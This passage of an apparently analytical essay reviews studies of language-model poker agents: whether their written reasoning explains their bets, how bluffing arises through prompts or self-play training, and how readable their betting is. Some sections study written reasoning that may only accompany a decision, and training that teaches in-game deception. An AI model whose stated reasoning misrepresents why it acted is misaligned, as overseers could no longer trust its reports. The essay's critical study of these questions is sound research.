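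Researchers can misread cards too, as Singla and colleagues did in one hand they describe. Kimi held the queen and jack of hearts, and the board was the four, two and six of hearts with the nine of diamonds, which gave it a flush. Kimi wrote that it had a flush and bet $180 for value. The researchers call this a hallucination and say Kimi still needed another heart. They list its equity against pairs as about 35%, right at their cutoff for a bluff, so their error brought a correct value bet close to meeting their definition of a bluff.

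### How far to trust the written reasoning

The only evidence that Grok was bluffing in its showcase hand is its written reasoning, and the cards suggest that it wasn't. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the reasoning led to the bet or only accompanied it.

In Poker Arena, the judge reads the two or three sentences an agent submits with its action. Five of the seven models, including Grok, could also reason at greater length before replying. The short text may therefore summarise or justify a decision the model had already made.

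Dai and colleagues had a language model rate 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models, from 0 to 2, on whether the reasoning led to the action taken. The averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini, so reasoning and action usually matched, but not always. These models are older and mostly smaller than those in Poker Arena, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Even a close match between an agent's stated reasoning and its action does not show that the reasoning produced the action. Dai and colleagues also built ToolPoker, a system that gets its moves from a conventional poker solver and then explains them. Its explanations match its moves closely, scoring 1.94 for consistency, because it already has the solver's answer when it writes them.

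Training can also improve a model's explanations more than its understanding. The same researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning and then rewarded it for good moves. The trained model sounded like a professional but still got basic facts about the hand wrong. In Leduc Hold'em, its score for strategic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, higher than o4-mini's 1.80. In Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, its score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.87 to 1.12, well below o4-mini's 1.65.

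Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what an agent thought of its cards than of why it bet. When Claude wrote that it had "complete air", the simplest explanation is that it was treating the hand as worthless. A stated purpose is harder to check, but it becomes more credible if it correctly predicts what the agent will do in other situations. For example, Grok wrote that cautious players fold to repeated bets, so researchers could replay the hand with DeepSeek's statistics changed to those of a player who hardly ever folds. If Grok still made the second bet and gave a new reason, the original reason probably didn't drive the bet.

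### The case for leaving intent out

Given these problems, there is a reasonable case for defining bluffs by behaviour alone. The same definition would then apply to people, solvers and language models, including programs that write nothing. An agent couldn't change its score by wording its reasoning differently. The definition also matches what the opponent has to respond to, since DeepSeek faced the same two bets whatever Grok was thinking. Solvers bluff without considering what their opponents think, so a definition that required this would exclude some of the best bluffers.

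The definitions above are weak partly because they judge one bet at a time. A player's bets over many hands would be more informative, and researchers could use them to tell bluffs from mistakes without reading the player's reasoning. In von Neumann's model, a sound player bets the best and worst hands and checks those in between. A player who merely overrates weak hands would probably bet middling hands more often than terrible ones, because middling hands are easier to mistake for good ones.

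Such a test needs far more data than six bluffs, and it measures a player's habits rather than explaining any single bet. To decide whether a particular bet was a bluff, researchers still need evidence of what the player believed, which for a language-model agent usually means its written reasoning. The distinction between bluffs and mistakes also affects what to expect from better models. An agent that bets weak hands because it misreads them should do so less as it gets better at reading cards, while one that bets them as a bluff may do so more often and more successfully.

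## In what sense the bluffing is emergent

Researchers often call bluffing by language-model agents "emergent". The word can mean that nobody told the agent to bluff, that nobody trained it to, or that its training text contained nothing about bluffing.

The claim about training text is false for any ordinary chatbot model, because the text these models are trained on includes poker strategy. Lin and Hou (2026) make a strong case for emergence in *Readable Minds*, but even they concede that their model had probably been trained on text about poker strategy. Their agents' notes are full of poker jargon, such as "calling station" for a player who calls too much. Leaving strategy advice out of a prompt does not remove what the model learned in training.

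To test this claim properly, researchers would need a model whose training text left out poker, or at least a new game that works like poker but looks nothing like it. Pluribus and the CFR program that Začiragić and colleagues studied come closer to this ideal, because they calculate their strategies and used no training text. Both bluffed, so bluffing can arise without examples to copy. A chatbot's bluffing isn't evidence of this, because the chatbot may have learned from examples in its training text.

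The other two claims could still be true of language models, and they need separate evidence.

### Notes on opponents and two kinds of bluff

Lin and Hou seated three agents at a table, all running Claude Sonnet 4, for sessions of 100 hands. Each agent started with 10,000 chips, and the blinds stayed at 50 and 100. In ten sessions, each agent could keep a file of notes and rewrite it between hands. In the other ten, the agents were told not to create or open any files. In half of the sessions in each group, the agents also received strategy advice about the price of a call, the order of betting and which hands to play. This gave four conditions with five sessions each. The sessions produced about 6,000 records, each covering one agent's play in one hand.

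The researchers counted two kinds of bluff. A simple bluff is a raise with a weak hand, whoever the opponent is. In the other kind, the agent uses an opponent model and raises because it expects this particular opponent to fold. For example, one agent noted that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" and later raised with a nine and a six in three consecutive betting rounds, which forced a fold.

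| Notes allowed | Strategy advice | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

A hand counts if any of the three agents bluffed, so each agent bluffed less often than the table may suggest. If the agents bluffed independently of one another, each made a simple bluff in roughly 5 to 9% of its hands.

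Simple bluffs turned up in every group, including the one with neither notes nor advice. This is fairly good evidence that the agents bluff without being told to. But Lin and Hou don't state how weak a hand must be for a raise to count as a bluff, and some of these raises may have been mistakes.

Bluffs based on a model of the opponent appeared only where agents could keep notes. The researchers scored the notes from 0 to 5. Notes that don't mention opponents score 0, labels such as "aggressive player" score 2, and predictions about what an opponent will do in a given situation score 3. Notes on what the opponent thinks of the agent, such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through", get the top score. Agents usually wrote labels within the first seven hands and predictions by hands 8 to 15. Agents without notes scored zero in all ten sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is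 necessary and sufficient for this kind of reasoning about others.

Strategy advice had a smaller effect. Agents with notes but no advice wrote about their opponents at nearly the same level as those with both. They also played more aggressively, making about four bets or raises for every call, compared with two to three in the other groups.

### Why the split is so clean

The scores for reasoning about opponents come from the agents' note files. Half of the agents were not allowed to keep note files, and an audit after the experiment confirmed that they had none. These agents would have scored zero even if they had thought about their opponents on every hand. The number of scored notes fits this explanation. The coders scored 2,950 saved versions, and ten sessions of 100 hands with three agents would produce 3,000 if each agent saved one version per hand. That leaves little or nothing from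 the other ten sessions.

The agents without notes may well have had views about their opponents. Lin and Hou write that these agents received equivalent information through their context window, the text a model can see while it works. An agent that can see earlier hands doesn't need a file of notes to notice that an opponent folds a lot.

It is less clear how the researchers identified bluffs based on an opponent model, because they do not say what text the coders read. If the coders relied on the notes, the zeros were again guaranteed. If they read what every agent wrote as it made each bet, the difference between agents would be a real finding about memory.

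The reported p-value for the split in scores, 0.008, can't settle this. It is the lowest value the test can produce with five sessions in each group. It shows that the groups did not overlap, but any method that automatically gave one group zero would produce the same value. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the notes, and GPT-4o rescored a sample of 127. The two models gave the same score 79.5% of the time, which is fairly consistent but doesn't help where there were no notes to score.

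Lin and Hou acknowledge part of the problem. One group was invited to write and the other was forbidden to, so the effect of keeping notes can't be separated from the effect of stopping to reflect. They suggest adding a group that reflects on its opponents but keeps no notes. Coders would also need to score the same kind of text for every group.

### Whether the notes were accurate or useful

The researchers checked 56 of the agents' labels against how the opponents actually played. Of these, 31 (55.4%) pointed in the right direction, which is not distinguishable from chance. Agents used stronger language about opponents whose play was more unusual (correlation 0.36). They may have been able to tell which opponents stood out without reliably knowing how those opponents differed.

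There may also have been few lasting differences between the players to find, since all three ran the same model. Any that existed came from chance and from the players' own notes. If an agent writes that Doyle folds to aggression, Doyle may have had a run of bad cards, or all three agents may fold to aggression.

An agent can still bluff because of a mistaken belief, as people often do. Inaccurate notes therefore do not show that the agent had some other reason for the bluff. They do weaken the claim of Lin and Hou that the opponent models were "functionally effective", and their other evidence for it is thin:

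- After an agent first labelled an opponent, its play against that opponent changed about twice as much as the play of agents without notes did at arbitrary points. A significance test could not rule out chance (p = 0.26).
- Before the flop, agents with notes and advice followed a standard chart of cautious play 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those with advice alone. The abstract calls this a departure from optimal play in order to exploit opponents. But the chart allows only the best 15 to 25% of hands, and the methods section says that good three-player strategy plays 45 to 55%. Some of the departures may simply have been better poker.
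- With notes and advice, the richest player finished an average of 45,246 chips ahead of the poorest. Three players who start with 10,000 chips each have only 30,000 between them, so this is impossible unless they could buy more, which the researchers do not mention.

Lin and Hou also write that the emergence depended on memory and "not on model scale or training data". They tested a single model, so they varied neither.

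*Poker Arena* does not clearly support a large effect of notes either. The matched sessions that Singla and colleagues ran were inconclusive. All seven models kept notes in the main tournament, but none did well on a measure of opponent reading, which combines how differently a model plays against different opponents with how specific its reasoning about them is. Grok scored highest, at 0.46 out of 1. By the researchers' guide, even 0.5 means that a model either plays the same way against everyone or mentions its opponents only in general terms.

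### What the prompts asked for

Lin and Hou's prompt told even the agents without strategy advice to play poker and track opponents. An agent with that instruction and a file to write in would be expected to take notes about opponents, so the notes are weak evidence for Lin and Hou's claim that this reasoning was unprompted. The instruction didn't mention bluffing, however, so the simple bluffs are still good evidence that agents make them without being asked.

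The prompts that Singla and colleagues used go further. Besides the lines about private reasoning and how opponents see the model, they include the model's own statistics under the label "your table image", poker slang for a player's reputation. The prompt for updating notes also asks for "exploits", meaning ways to take advantage of opponents. A model that follows these instructions is already considering what its opponents believe and how to profit from it, which is most of what bluffing requires. The published prompt abridges the strategy advice, so readers can't check whether the full version mentions bluffing. Grok's bluffs in that tournament are therefore weaker evidence of emergence than the simple bluffs by agents with no advice.

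Prompts in other studies range from neutral to explicit about bluffing. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives its model the rules of Kuhn poker, a list of legal actions and the goal of making "optimal decisions to win". The prompt doesn't mention reputation, opponents' beliefs or bluffing. In *EpiAgent* (2026), by contrast, the prompt assigns each player one of four styles. An "Over-Bluffer" should bet often with weak hands to pressure opponents, and a "Balanced" player should bluff at theoretically sound rates, so both are following instructions when they bluff.

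Even a neutral prompt indirectly encourages bluffing, because good poker usually includes some bluffs, and an agent that has learned this and has the goal of winning chips has a reason to bluff. It would be more surprising if a capable agent never bluffed. Researchers could measure the effect of the prompt's wording by comparing how often the same agent bluffs with and without the lines about table image and private reasoning.

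### How an agent can learn to bluff by playing itself

Lin and Hou used commercial models without training them on poker, as did Singla and colleagues. Neither team could check what the developers had already trained the models on, since AI companies do not publish full lists of their training tasks. Studies in which researchers train the models themselves give better evidence of how training affects bluffing.

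These studies use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that led to good results and avoid those that led to bad ones. In self-play, the same model takes every seat, so its opponents improve as it does. The reward can be just the chips won or lost. Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, is simple enough to show how this training can produce bluffing.

Suppose that at first the model never bets the jack, the lowest card, and always folds the queen to a bet. If it moves first with the jack and checks, it loses its opening chip. But models choose their actions with some randomness, so it will occasionally bet the jack. Half the time the opponent has the king and calls, and the model loses two chips. The other half, the opponent has the queen and folds, and the model gains one. Betting the jack loses half a chip on average, which is better than losing a whole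 one. So training makes the model bet the jack more often, although nobody has rewarded bluffing itself.

As these bets become more common, it becomes a mistake to always fold the queen. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. If a share *q* of the bets are made with jacks, calling earns on average

2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2,

which is better than −1 once *q* is above a quarter. The model then learns to call with the queen more often. If it calls a share *c* of the time, a bet with the jack earns on average

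−1/2 − 3*c*/2,

which is worse than −1 once *c* is above a third. At that point, bluffing becomes a losing habit and training reduces it again.

These turning points are the equilibrium values Kuhn found. At equilibrium, a quarter of bets are bluffs, and the second player calls with the queen a third of the time. The model may keep swinging around these values without settling. Counterfactual regret minimisation deals with this by averaging the strategies from all rounds, which ordinary language-model training does not do.

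A model can learn to bluff without being rewarded for bluffing itself, but the bluffing is emergent only in a fairly weak sense. The rules and the reward make bluffing profitable, and anyone who had solved the game could predict that training would produce it. Whether such training also makes a model more deceptive outside the game is a separate question.

### What training on poker has produced

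Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by self-play in Kuhn poker. The reward was the chips won or lost, with small adjustments for answer format and length. Because the first player is at a disadvantage, they compared each result only with others from the same seat. After 200 rounds of training, they tested the model over 1,000 games against an opponent playing an exact equilibrium strategy. The table gives the average result in chips per game.

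| Player | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.148 | −0.141 |
| After self-play in Kuhn poker | −0.107 | −0.103 |
| Perfect play | −0.056 | +0.056 |

The trained model was still far from perfect, and its improvement may be due to luck. Players win or lose one or two chips per game, so luck typically moves an average over 1,000 games by about 0.04 chips, which is the size of the gain. SPIRAL, a similar self-play method that the researchers ran for comparison, lost 0.301 chips per game when moving first, which was worse than the untrained model.

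Results against this opponent also can't show whether the model learned to bluff. An equilibrium opponent calls with the queen a third of the time, so by the formula above, a bet with the jack loses one chip on average, the same as a check. A model that bluffs with every jack and one that never bluffs would therefore get the same average result if they played their other cards equally well. The model's extra losses must come from other errors, such as folding the king or calling with the jack. To find out whether it learned to bluff, researchers would have to count how often it bets the jack, or measure its exploitability.

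For the same reason, self-play should teach bluffing better than practice against a fixed equilibrium opponent, which never gives the model a reason to bluff more or less. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model against such an opponent. That model did about as well in Kuhn poker as the self-play model, but it failed completely at the study's other games, including Leduc Hold'em. The researchers attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning the model had adapted too closely to one opponent and one game.

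Self-play improved the models' results in Leduc Hold'em, a game they never trained on. The researchers scored play from 0, the worst result they observed, to 100, the best possible. An eight-billion-parameter model's Leduc score rose from 7 to 54 after self-play in Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The model learned something that helped it in a larger form of poker, but these scores also measure winnings, not how often the model bluffed.

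*EpiAgent* tests more directly whether a model uses its beliefs about an opponent. Two players, both run by the small model Qwen2.5-3B, play five rounds of Kuhn poker, and whoever finishes with more chips wins. Before each action, the model guesses which of the four styles its opponent has. Training rewards guesses that help predict the opponent's next move, and separately rewards winning. The researchers then kept the trained model fixed and changed only the belief it acted on. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1:

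| Belief about the opponent | Average result in one seat | Average result in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Random style | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own guess | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The true style | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The model did better in both seats when its beliefs were more accurate. Some of the difference could be noise, since the results with the model's own guesses varied by about 0.08 or 0.09 between runs. Still, this is the kind of test Lin and Hou lacked. They could have given an agent another agent's notes, or notes that contradicted its own, and checked whether its bluffs changed.

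The experiment is less informative about how bluffing arises, because its prompts already describe bluffing. The reward also differs from that of ordinary poker. In the last round, a player with a comfortable lead has no reason to risk a bluff, while one who is behind may have to.

In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write notes for the player, which they leave unchanged. Both are versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and the game is Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The opponents run the same model with scripted styles. One script, the "River Bluff Specialist", instructs the opponent to keep raising on the last card when it has nothing and the shared cards make a straight or flush possible. Each game consists of two hands with the same cards, and the players swap seats in between. After each game, the second model revises the notes, and its reward is the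 number of chips the player wins in the next game.

Over five games, the player lost an average of 1.36 chips per game without notes and 0.23 with notes from an untrained writer, but won 2.03 with notes from the trained writer. When the researchers instead gave the player its opponent's actual script, it still lost 0.48. Accurate knowledge of an opponent was not enough to win, and the player did much better with notes on what to do. This may be another reason to doubt that the notes in Lin and Hou's experiment improved the agents' play merely by describing opponents.

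One published example shows how such notes can lead to a bluff. After two games, the trained writer advised the player not to fold to raises, and to raise more often on the flop and turn. In the next game, the player held a queen and a four with no pair, against a pair of sixes. After the turn, only the three remaining queens could have put it ahead, which gave it about 7% equity. The player kept raising and won 13 chips when the opponent folded.

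This was a successful bluff, judged by the cards and the bets. But the advice did not mention bluffing, weak hands or making the opponent fold, and the player may just have been following it. The writer recorded that its strategy had been effective and kept the advice to raise. In this way, an agent could pick up a habit of bluffing without planning to mislead anyone.

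## How much the agents' bets give away

A successful bluff hides one weak hand until the opponent folds. Concealment is broader and means playing so that one's bets, checks and calls do not reveal one's cards. What an opponent can infer from a bet depends on which other hands the player would have bet in the same way, so concealment is a property of a whole strategy rather than a single action. A player can bluff regularly and still be easy to read. If the player bets twice the pot with every bluff and half the pot with every strong hand, an attentive opponent will soon learn to tell the two apart.

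### Balanced ranges and mixing

In the sample hand, Ben raises to 800. If he does this only with high pairs or with an ace and a king, Ann knows that he has one of just 40 hands. If she folds, even a pair of aces wins him only the 200 chips she has already put in. When he just calls, Ann can rule out those 40 hands, and she can bet heavily on a flop with an ace or a king because he will seldom have a strong enough hand to stay in.

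Ben would be harder to read if he also raised with some weak hands, such as two neighbouring cards of the same suit from five-four to nine-eight. Adding these 20 hands would make a third of his raises weak. He would also need to call with a few of his strong hands. Players describe a range as balanced when each action includes strong and weak hands in proportions that an opponent cannot profit from knowing.

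Getting those proportions right usually requires mixing, which means choosing at random between actions with the same hand. Ben might have too many weak raises if he always raised with his low suited cards, and he would have too few if he never did. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) call this randomness "a mechanism for controlling information leakage" in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*. Mixing doesn't reduce a player's average winnings against an equilibrium opponent, because the actions a player mixes between at equilibrium are worth the same on average.

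Balance sometimes requires playing a hand that looks too weak to continue. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a player holds a ten and a nine on a flop of eight, six and five, and faces a raise. Without help, language models mostly fold, since only a seven would complete the straight. A solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play, sometimes calls and sometimes raises here, but never folds. One reason is that a seven would give the player the best possible straight. If the player always folded the ten and nine, the opponent could bet freely whenever a seven came, knowing the player could not have that straight.

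However, concealment alone doesn't win, because a player who does the same thing with every hand reveals nothing about the cards but also makes no use of them. Provost and colleagues tested two such players against their poker program. One that always checked or called lost 241 big blinds per 100 hands, and one that always bet everything lost 381. A good player has to act on the cards without revealing information that an opponent can profitably use.

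### Taking luck out of the results

To measure how well a model plays, researchers must first separate skill from luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the correction that most of this research uses. It works best when researchers know exactly how one player chooses its actions, as Provost and colleagues do for their own program. AIVAT replaces the actual result of a hand with an average over all the cards that player could have held, weighted by how likely it was to act as it did with each. It then subtracts how much each dealt card helped or hurt compared with the average card. It makes a similar adjustment for the known player's random choices, so the opponent gets no credit if the program happens to fold where it usually calls.

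These adjustments average to zero over many hands, even if the estimates behind them are poor, so an agent can't improve its expected score by tailoring its play to them. Better estimates remove more of the luck. In two-player no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds a hand to about 4. With those figures, luck would typically move the average over 5,000 hands by 18 big blinds per 100 hands without the correction and by 6 with it.

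In the benchmark, GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 in actual chips, but correcting for luck turns this into a loss of 17.84 bb/100. Averaging over the cards the program could have held reduces the gain to 5.52. The cards dealt had favoured GPT-5.4 by 9.59 and the program's random choices had favoured it by 13.77, and subtracting both from 5.52 gives the loss.

### Language models against GTO Wizard

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to equilibrium and does not adjust to its opponents. The models had no calculators or other tools. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), with one standard deviation for the corrected figures.

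| Model | Chips won or lost | After AIVAT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

The top three are too close to rank, but the improvement since GPT-4 is far larger than luck could explain. OpenAI's models cut their losses from 136.2 to 16 bb/100 in two years and nine months. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI in an earlier match, so the best language models are now roughly level with Slumbot. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score in *Poker Arena* but lost 60 bb/100 here, which is another reason not to judge a player's whole strategy by a handful of bluffs.

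GPT-5.3 had the best score, but its play before the flop was easy to read. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others it played, which is the mistake Ben made in the example above. Provost and colleagues point out that a clever opponent could easily work out what the second raise meant. They found much less mixing in the models' play than in their own program's, and suggest that the models look for the best action for the hand they hold without accounting for the other hands they could have held.

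GPT-5.3 also misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, or the reverse. The notation may be part of the cause. In all five examples of this error the researchers print, the second card is a spade, which the software writes as "s". Poker players also use "s" for "suited", meaning two cards of the same suit. A model given "Qd9s", the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, described its hand as "Q9s", a queen and nine of the same suit. If the notation is the cause, a clearer format could prevent some of these errors without making the model any better at poker.

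### Why a good score can hide a readable strategy

The benchmark doesn't directly measure how much a model's bets give away. Provost and colleagues distinguish between the mistake of choosing an action that loses money even against a perfect opponent and the mistake of choosing reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies. Rock-paper-scissors has only the second type. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who notices the pattern. GTO Wizard AI never looks for patterns, so GPT-5.3 lost nothing extra by being predictable, and its score reflects only mistakes of the first type.

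The prompt also told the models that they were playing a solver that approximates equilibrium. A model that understood this could reasonably have chosen not to conceal its hand, because an opponent with a fixed strategy cannot exploit what the model's bets reveal. The lack of mixing is therefore stronger evidence of what the models do by default than of what they can do.

A direct measure would be exploitability, the amount a strategy loses to the opponent who answers it best. Full hold'em is too large to calculate this exactly, so researchers commonly use a tool called local best response to find a lower bound, as *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions* (2026) does for a specialised poker program. The tool requires the probability of each action with every hand the player could hold. A specialised program can supply these probabilities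 directly, but to estimate them for a language model, researchers would have to give it the same situation with up to 1,326 different hands, several times each, and then repeat the process at the next decision. GPT-5.4 cost about 38 cents a hand in ordinary play, so this would quickly become expensive.

### Knowing the concepts and applying them

Language models can explain balanced ranges and still fail to play them. Li and colleagues call this the "decision-binding problem". On their account, the models have learned the relevant ideas but often apply the wrong one to a given hand. PokerSkill, their system of expert rules, is meant to identify which idea applies.

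The rules include 12 tables for play before the flop, about 60 patterns of later betting and 23 classes of hand. Each class has a budget for betting and another for calling. For example, the model can usually bet in two rounds with a pair that uses the highest shared card, but can call only one or two bets with a weaker pair. The software subtracts the bets so far from these budgets and gives the model a short list of permitted actions.

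The researchers tested three models over at least 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, using AIVAT. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In those units, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 to 57, which equals a fall from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | −80 |
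| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 | −87 |
| Rules with no language model | – | −132 |

The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain than the others. Li and colleagues give a margin of error of 64 for its result with the rules, but they describe their margins as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another. If the margin is one standard error, the gain could be due to chance.

In one recorded hand, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs and reraised after the opponent's opening raise. Weak raises like this one, which GPT-5.3 lacked, would make GPT-5.5's raises with strong hands harder to identify. But the only reason GPT-5.5 gave was "GTO range table", meaning that it was following the expert chart, whose creators had already worked out how to hide strong hands.

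The PokerSkill results are hard to use as evidence for the decision-binding explanation, because the rules do more than help a model choose between ideas it already knows. They also give it new information, correct its reading of the cards and remove many bad options. In an earlier failure that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four on a board of two fours, two threes and a five. The model misread its cards as a king and a queen and called its hand "complete air", when it had a full house. PokerSkill's software would have fixed this error by labelling the hand correctly, which is different from helping the model choose the right concept.

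Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the rules' contribution from the model's. The version with no language model always took the first action on the permitted list, which may often be a poor choice. An agent that chose from the list at random, or by a simple rule of thumb, would have been a useful comparison.

That version also shows that a low loss does not prove concealment. Anyone with the published code could work out which hands lead it to make a given bet after the flop. It still did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt, because GTO Wizard AI did not try to work this out.

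### Is the knowledge missing?

Dai and colleagues also describe a gap between knowing and doing, but in the narrower sense that a model reasons its way to one action and then takes another. The other two flaws they list are relying on rules of thumb and getting facts about the hand wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, judged a king and a ten too weak to play when the hand had about 60% equity.

The models usually did what their reasoning recommended, but that reasoning was often wrong. Judging by their scores, factual errors were a larger problem than acting against their own reasoning. In Leduc Hold'em, every model scored above 1.5 out of 2 for acting in line with its reasoning. For factual accuracy, o4-mini scored 1.56 and the small model Qwen2.5-3B only 0.18. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, and these models are old.

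Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PokerSkill, explain poor mixing differently. They argue that the models never learned to mix, because writing about poker mostly explains single hands, often memorable ones, and recommends one action for each. It seldom records how often a balanced player would take each action with each hand. In a pilot experiment, they trained a model on posts from a poker forum. The model picked up the vocabulary and some rules of thumb, but not how to play a whole range.

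Their main experiment asked models directly for the solver's mix of actions with a particular hand, so a model had no reason to ignore concealment. It covered six models in eight configurations, up to GPT-5.5. On average, the probability a model gave each action differed from the solver's by 0.211. In a choice between two actions that the solver takes equally often, an error of that size is like answering 71% and 29%. The models picked the solver's most frequent action only 57% of the time.

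More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.5's error rose from 0.158 at a low reasoning setting to 0.186 at a high one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.235 to 0.268, though differences this small could be chance. Giving the models the solver's figures for the value of each hand raised their average error to 0.256. Giving them a written rule that contrasted the hand with similar ones the solver plays differently cut the error to 0.100 and raised agreement on the most frequent action to 76%.

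The software used the solver's answers to choose those contrasting hands, so the improvement shows that models can apply a good rule, but not that they could have found it. With mixing in particular, then, models seem more likely to lack the knowledge than to fail to use it. Even an agent that states the right probabilities still has to vary its actions from hand to hand to match them.

A model could avoid this by writing a program to do the randomising. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, models write poker programs that compete at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The stronger models tended to write balanced or aggressive programs, while the weaker ones wrote more defensive programs.

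### Public tournaments

Language models have played poker against one another in several public contests, including PokerBattle.ai in 2025 and Kaggle's Game Arena in 2026. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, but it was only slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost much less to run.

Luck can strongly affect rankings like these. Burch and colleagues describe an 80,000-hand match in which professionals beat a computer program by more than 9 bb/100, a huge margin in poker, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant. Given the spread they measured in two-player games, luck would typically move a 20,000-hand average by about 9 bb/100, nearly twice a strong professional's usual edge. The figure would differ at a ten-seat table.

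AIVAT is also less useful when every player is a language model, because nobody knows any player's exact strategy. It can then correct only for luck in the cards, and in tests by Burch and colleagues this reduced the standard deviation by only 18%. A model can also win a tournament against other language models by exploiting weak opponents, even if a stronger opponent could easily infer its hand from its bets.

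### How fast the gap is closing

There is good evidence that language models are quickly getting better at poker. GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt lost slightly less than GPT-5.3, and expert rules more than halved its loss. Newer models may do better still. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models went within months from barely winning that card game to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. But Slay the Spire has no opponent trying to infer the player's cards, so progress there is weak evidence about concealment.

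The evidence that models reveal too much is narrower, coming mainly from charts of their play before the flop and from the test of how well they predict a solver's mix. Both support this conclusion, though, and the August 2026 test found large errors even in GPT-5.5. Falling losses against GTO Wizard AI do not contradict it, because a model can stop making expensive mistakes and still be just as predictable.

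Provost and colleagues suggest adding an opponent that learns how each model plays. Researchers could then compare a model's losses to this opponent with its losses to the fixed program. If the adaptive opponent won much more, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much the model loses because its bets are readable.

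## Folding and cutting losses

When an opponent can read a player's bets, the opponent profits largely by folding at the right moments. A player who folds loses nothing more, so folding is the right choice whenever staying in would lose money on average.

### The price of a call

The condition for calling a possible bluff applies to any hand if equity replaces the chance that the bet is a bluff. Suppose a player must put in *C* chips to call and the pot holds *P*, this time counting the opponent's bet. If no betting remains after the call, calling makes money on average when the player's equity is above *C*/(*P* + *C*). Players know this comparison as "pot odds". A call needs 25% equity against a half-pot bet and 33% against a pot-sized one.

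The hand in which Grok bet twice against DeepSeek shows how the case for calling can weaken between bets. DeepSeek, with a king and a jack, was behind Grok's ace on the flop. Grok bet $40 into a pot of $75, so DeepSeek had to call $40 to win $115, which required 25.8% equity. It had 26.2% over every possible pair of cards still to come, so on the cards alone the call roughly broke even. DeepSeek called, and after the turn Grok bet $105 into a pot of $155. DeepSeek now needed 105/365, or 28.8%, but had only 13.6% with one card left, and it folded.

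The $70 DeepSeek had already put into the pot was a sunk cost. It was gone whether DeepSeek called or folded, so it had no bearing on the choice. Calling would have lost another $55 on average.

DeepSeek had to judge its chances against every hand Grok might hold. According to Singla and colleagues, it took the large bet as a sign of strength. DeepSeek was right to fold, but its reason was partly mistaken, because Grok had only an ace-high hand.

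### Whether to bluff again

Grok had a harder decision on the turn. It believed its hand was worthless, and its first bet had failed to make DeepSeek fold. It could check and give up, or risk another $105 to win the $155 in the pot. If it lost every time DeepSeek called, the second bluff had to work more than 105/260, or about 40%, of the time to be profitable.

If Grok had expected DeepSeek to fold only 30% of the time, betting would have lost $27 on average. Grok had already put in $70, so over the whole hand it would have lost $97 on average by betting and $70 by stopping. Wanting to recover the $70 would not have been a good reason to bet. If Grok had expected DeepSeek to fold 60% of the time, betting would have gained $51 on average, so stopping would have been a mistake. Grok's stated reason, that cautious players fold to repeated bets, was at least about what DeepSeek would do next.

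The first bet still mattered indirectly. It made the pot larger, which increased the reward for a successful second bluff. It also gave information, because an opponent who calls once would probably have folded their worst hands, and so may be harder to bluff again. The betting budgets in PokerSkill account for earlier bets. Without these budgets, Li and colleagues write, models tend to make decisions that are reasonable one at a time but don't fit together over a hand.

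### Discipline, timidity and chasing

A single fold seldom shows whether a player is disciplined and folds when calling costs too much for the hand, or is timid and folds at almost any price. To tell the difference, an observer has to see how the player's folds vary with the price and the cards.

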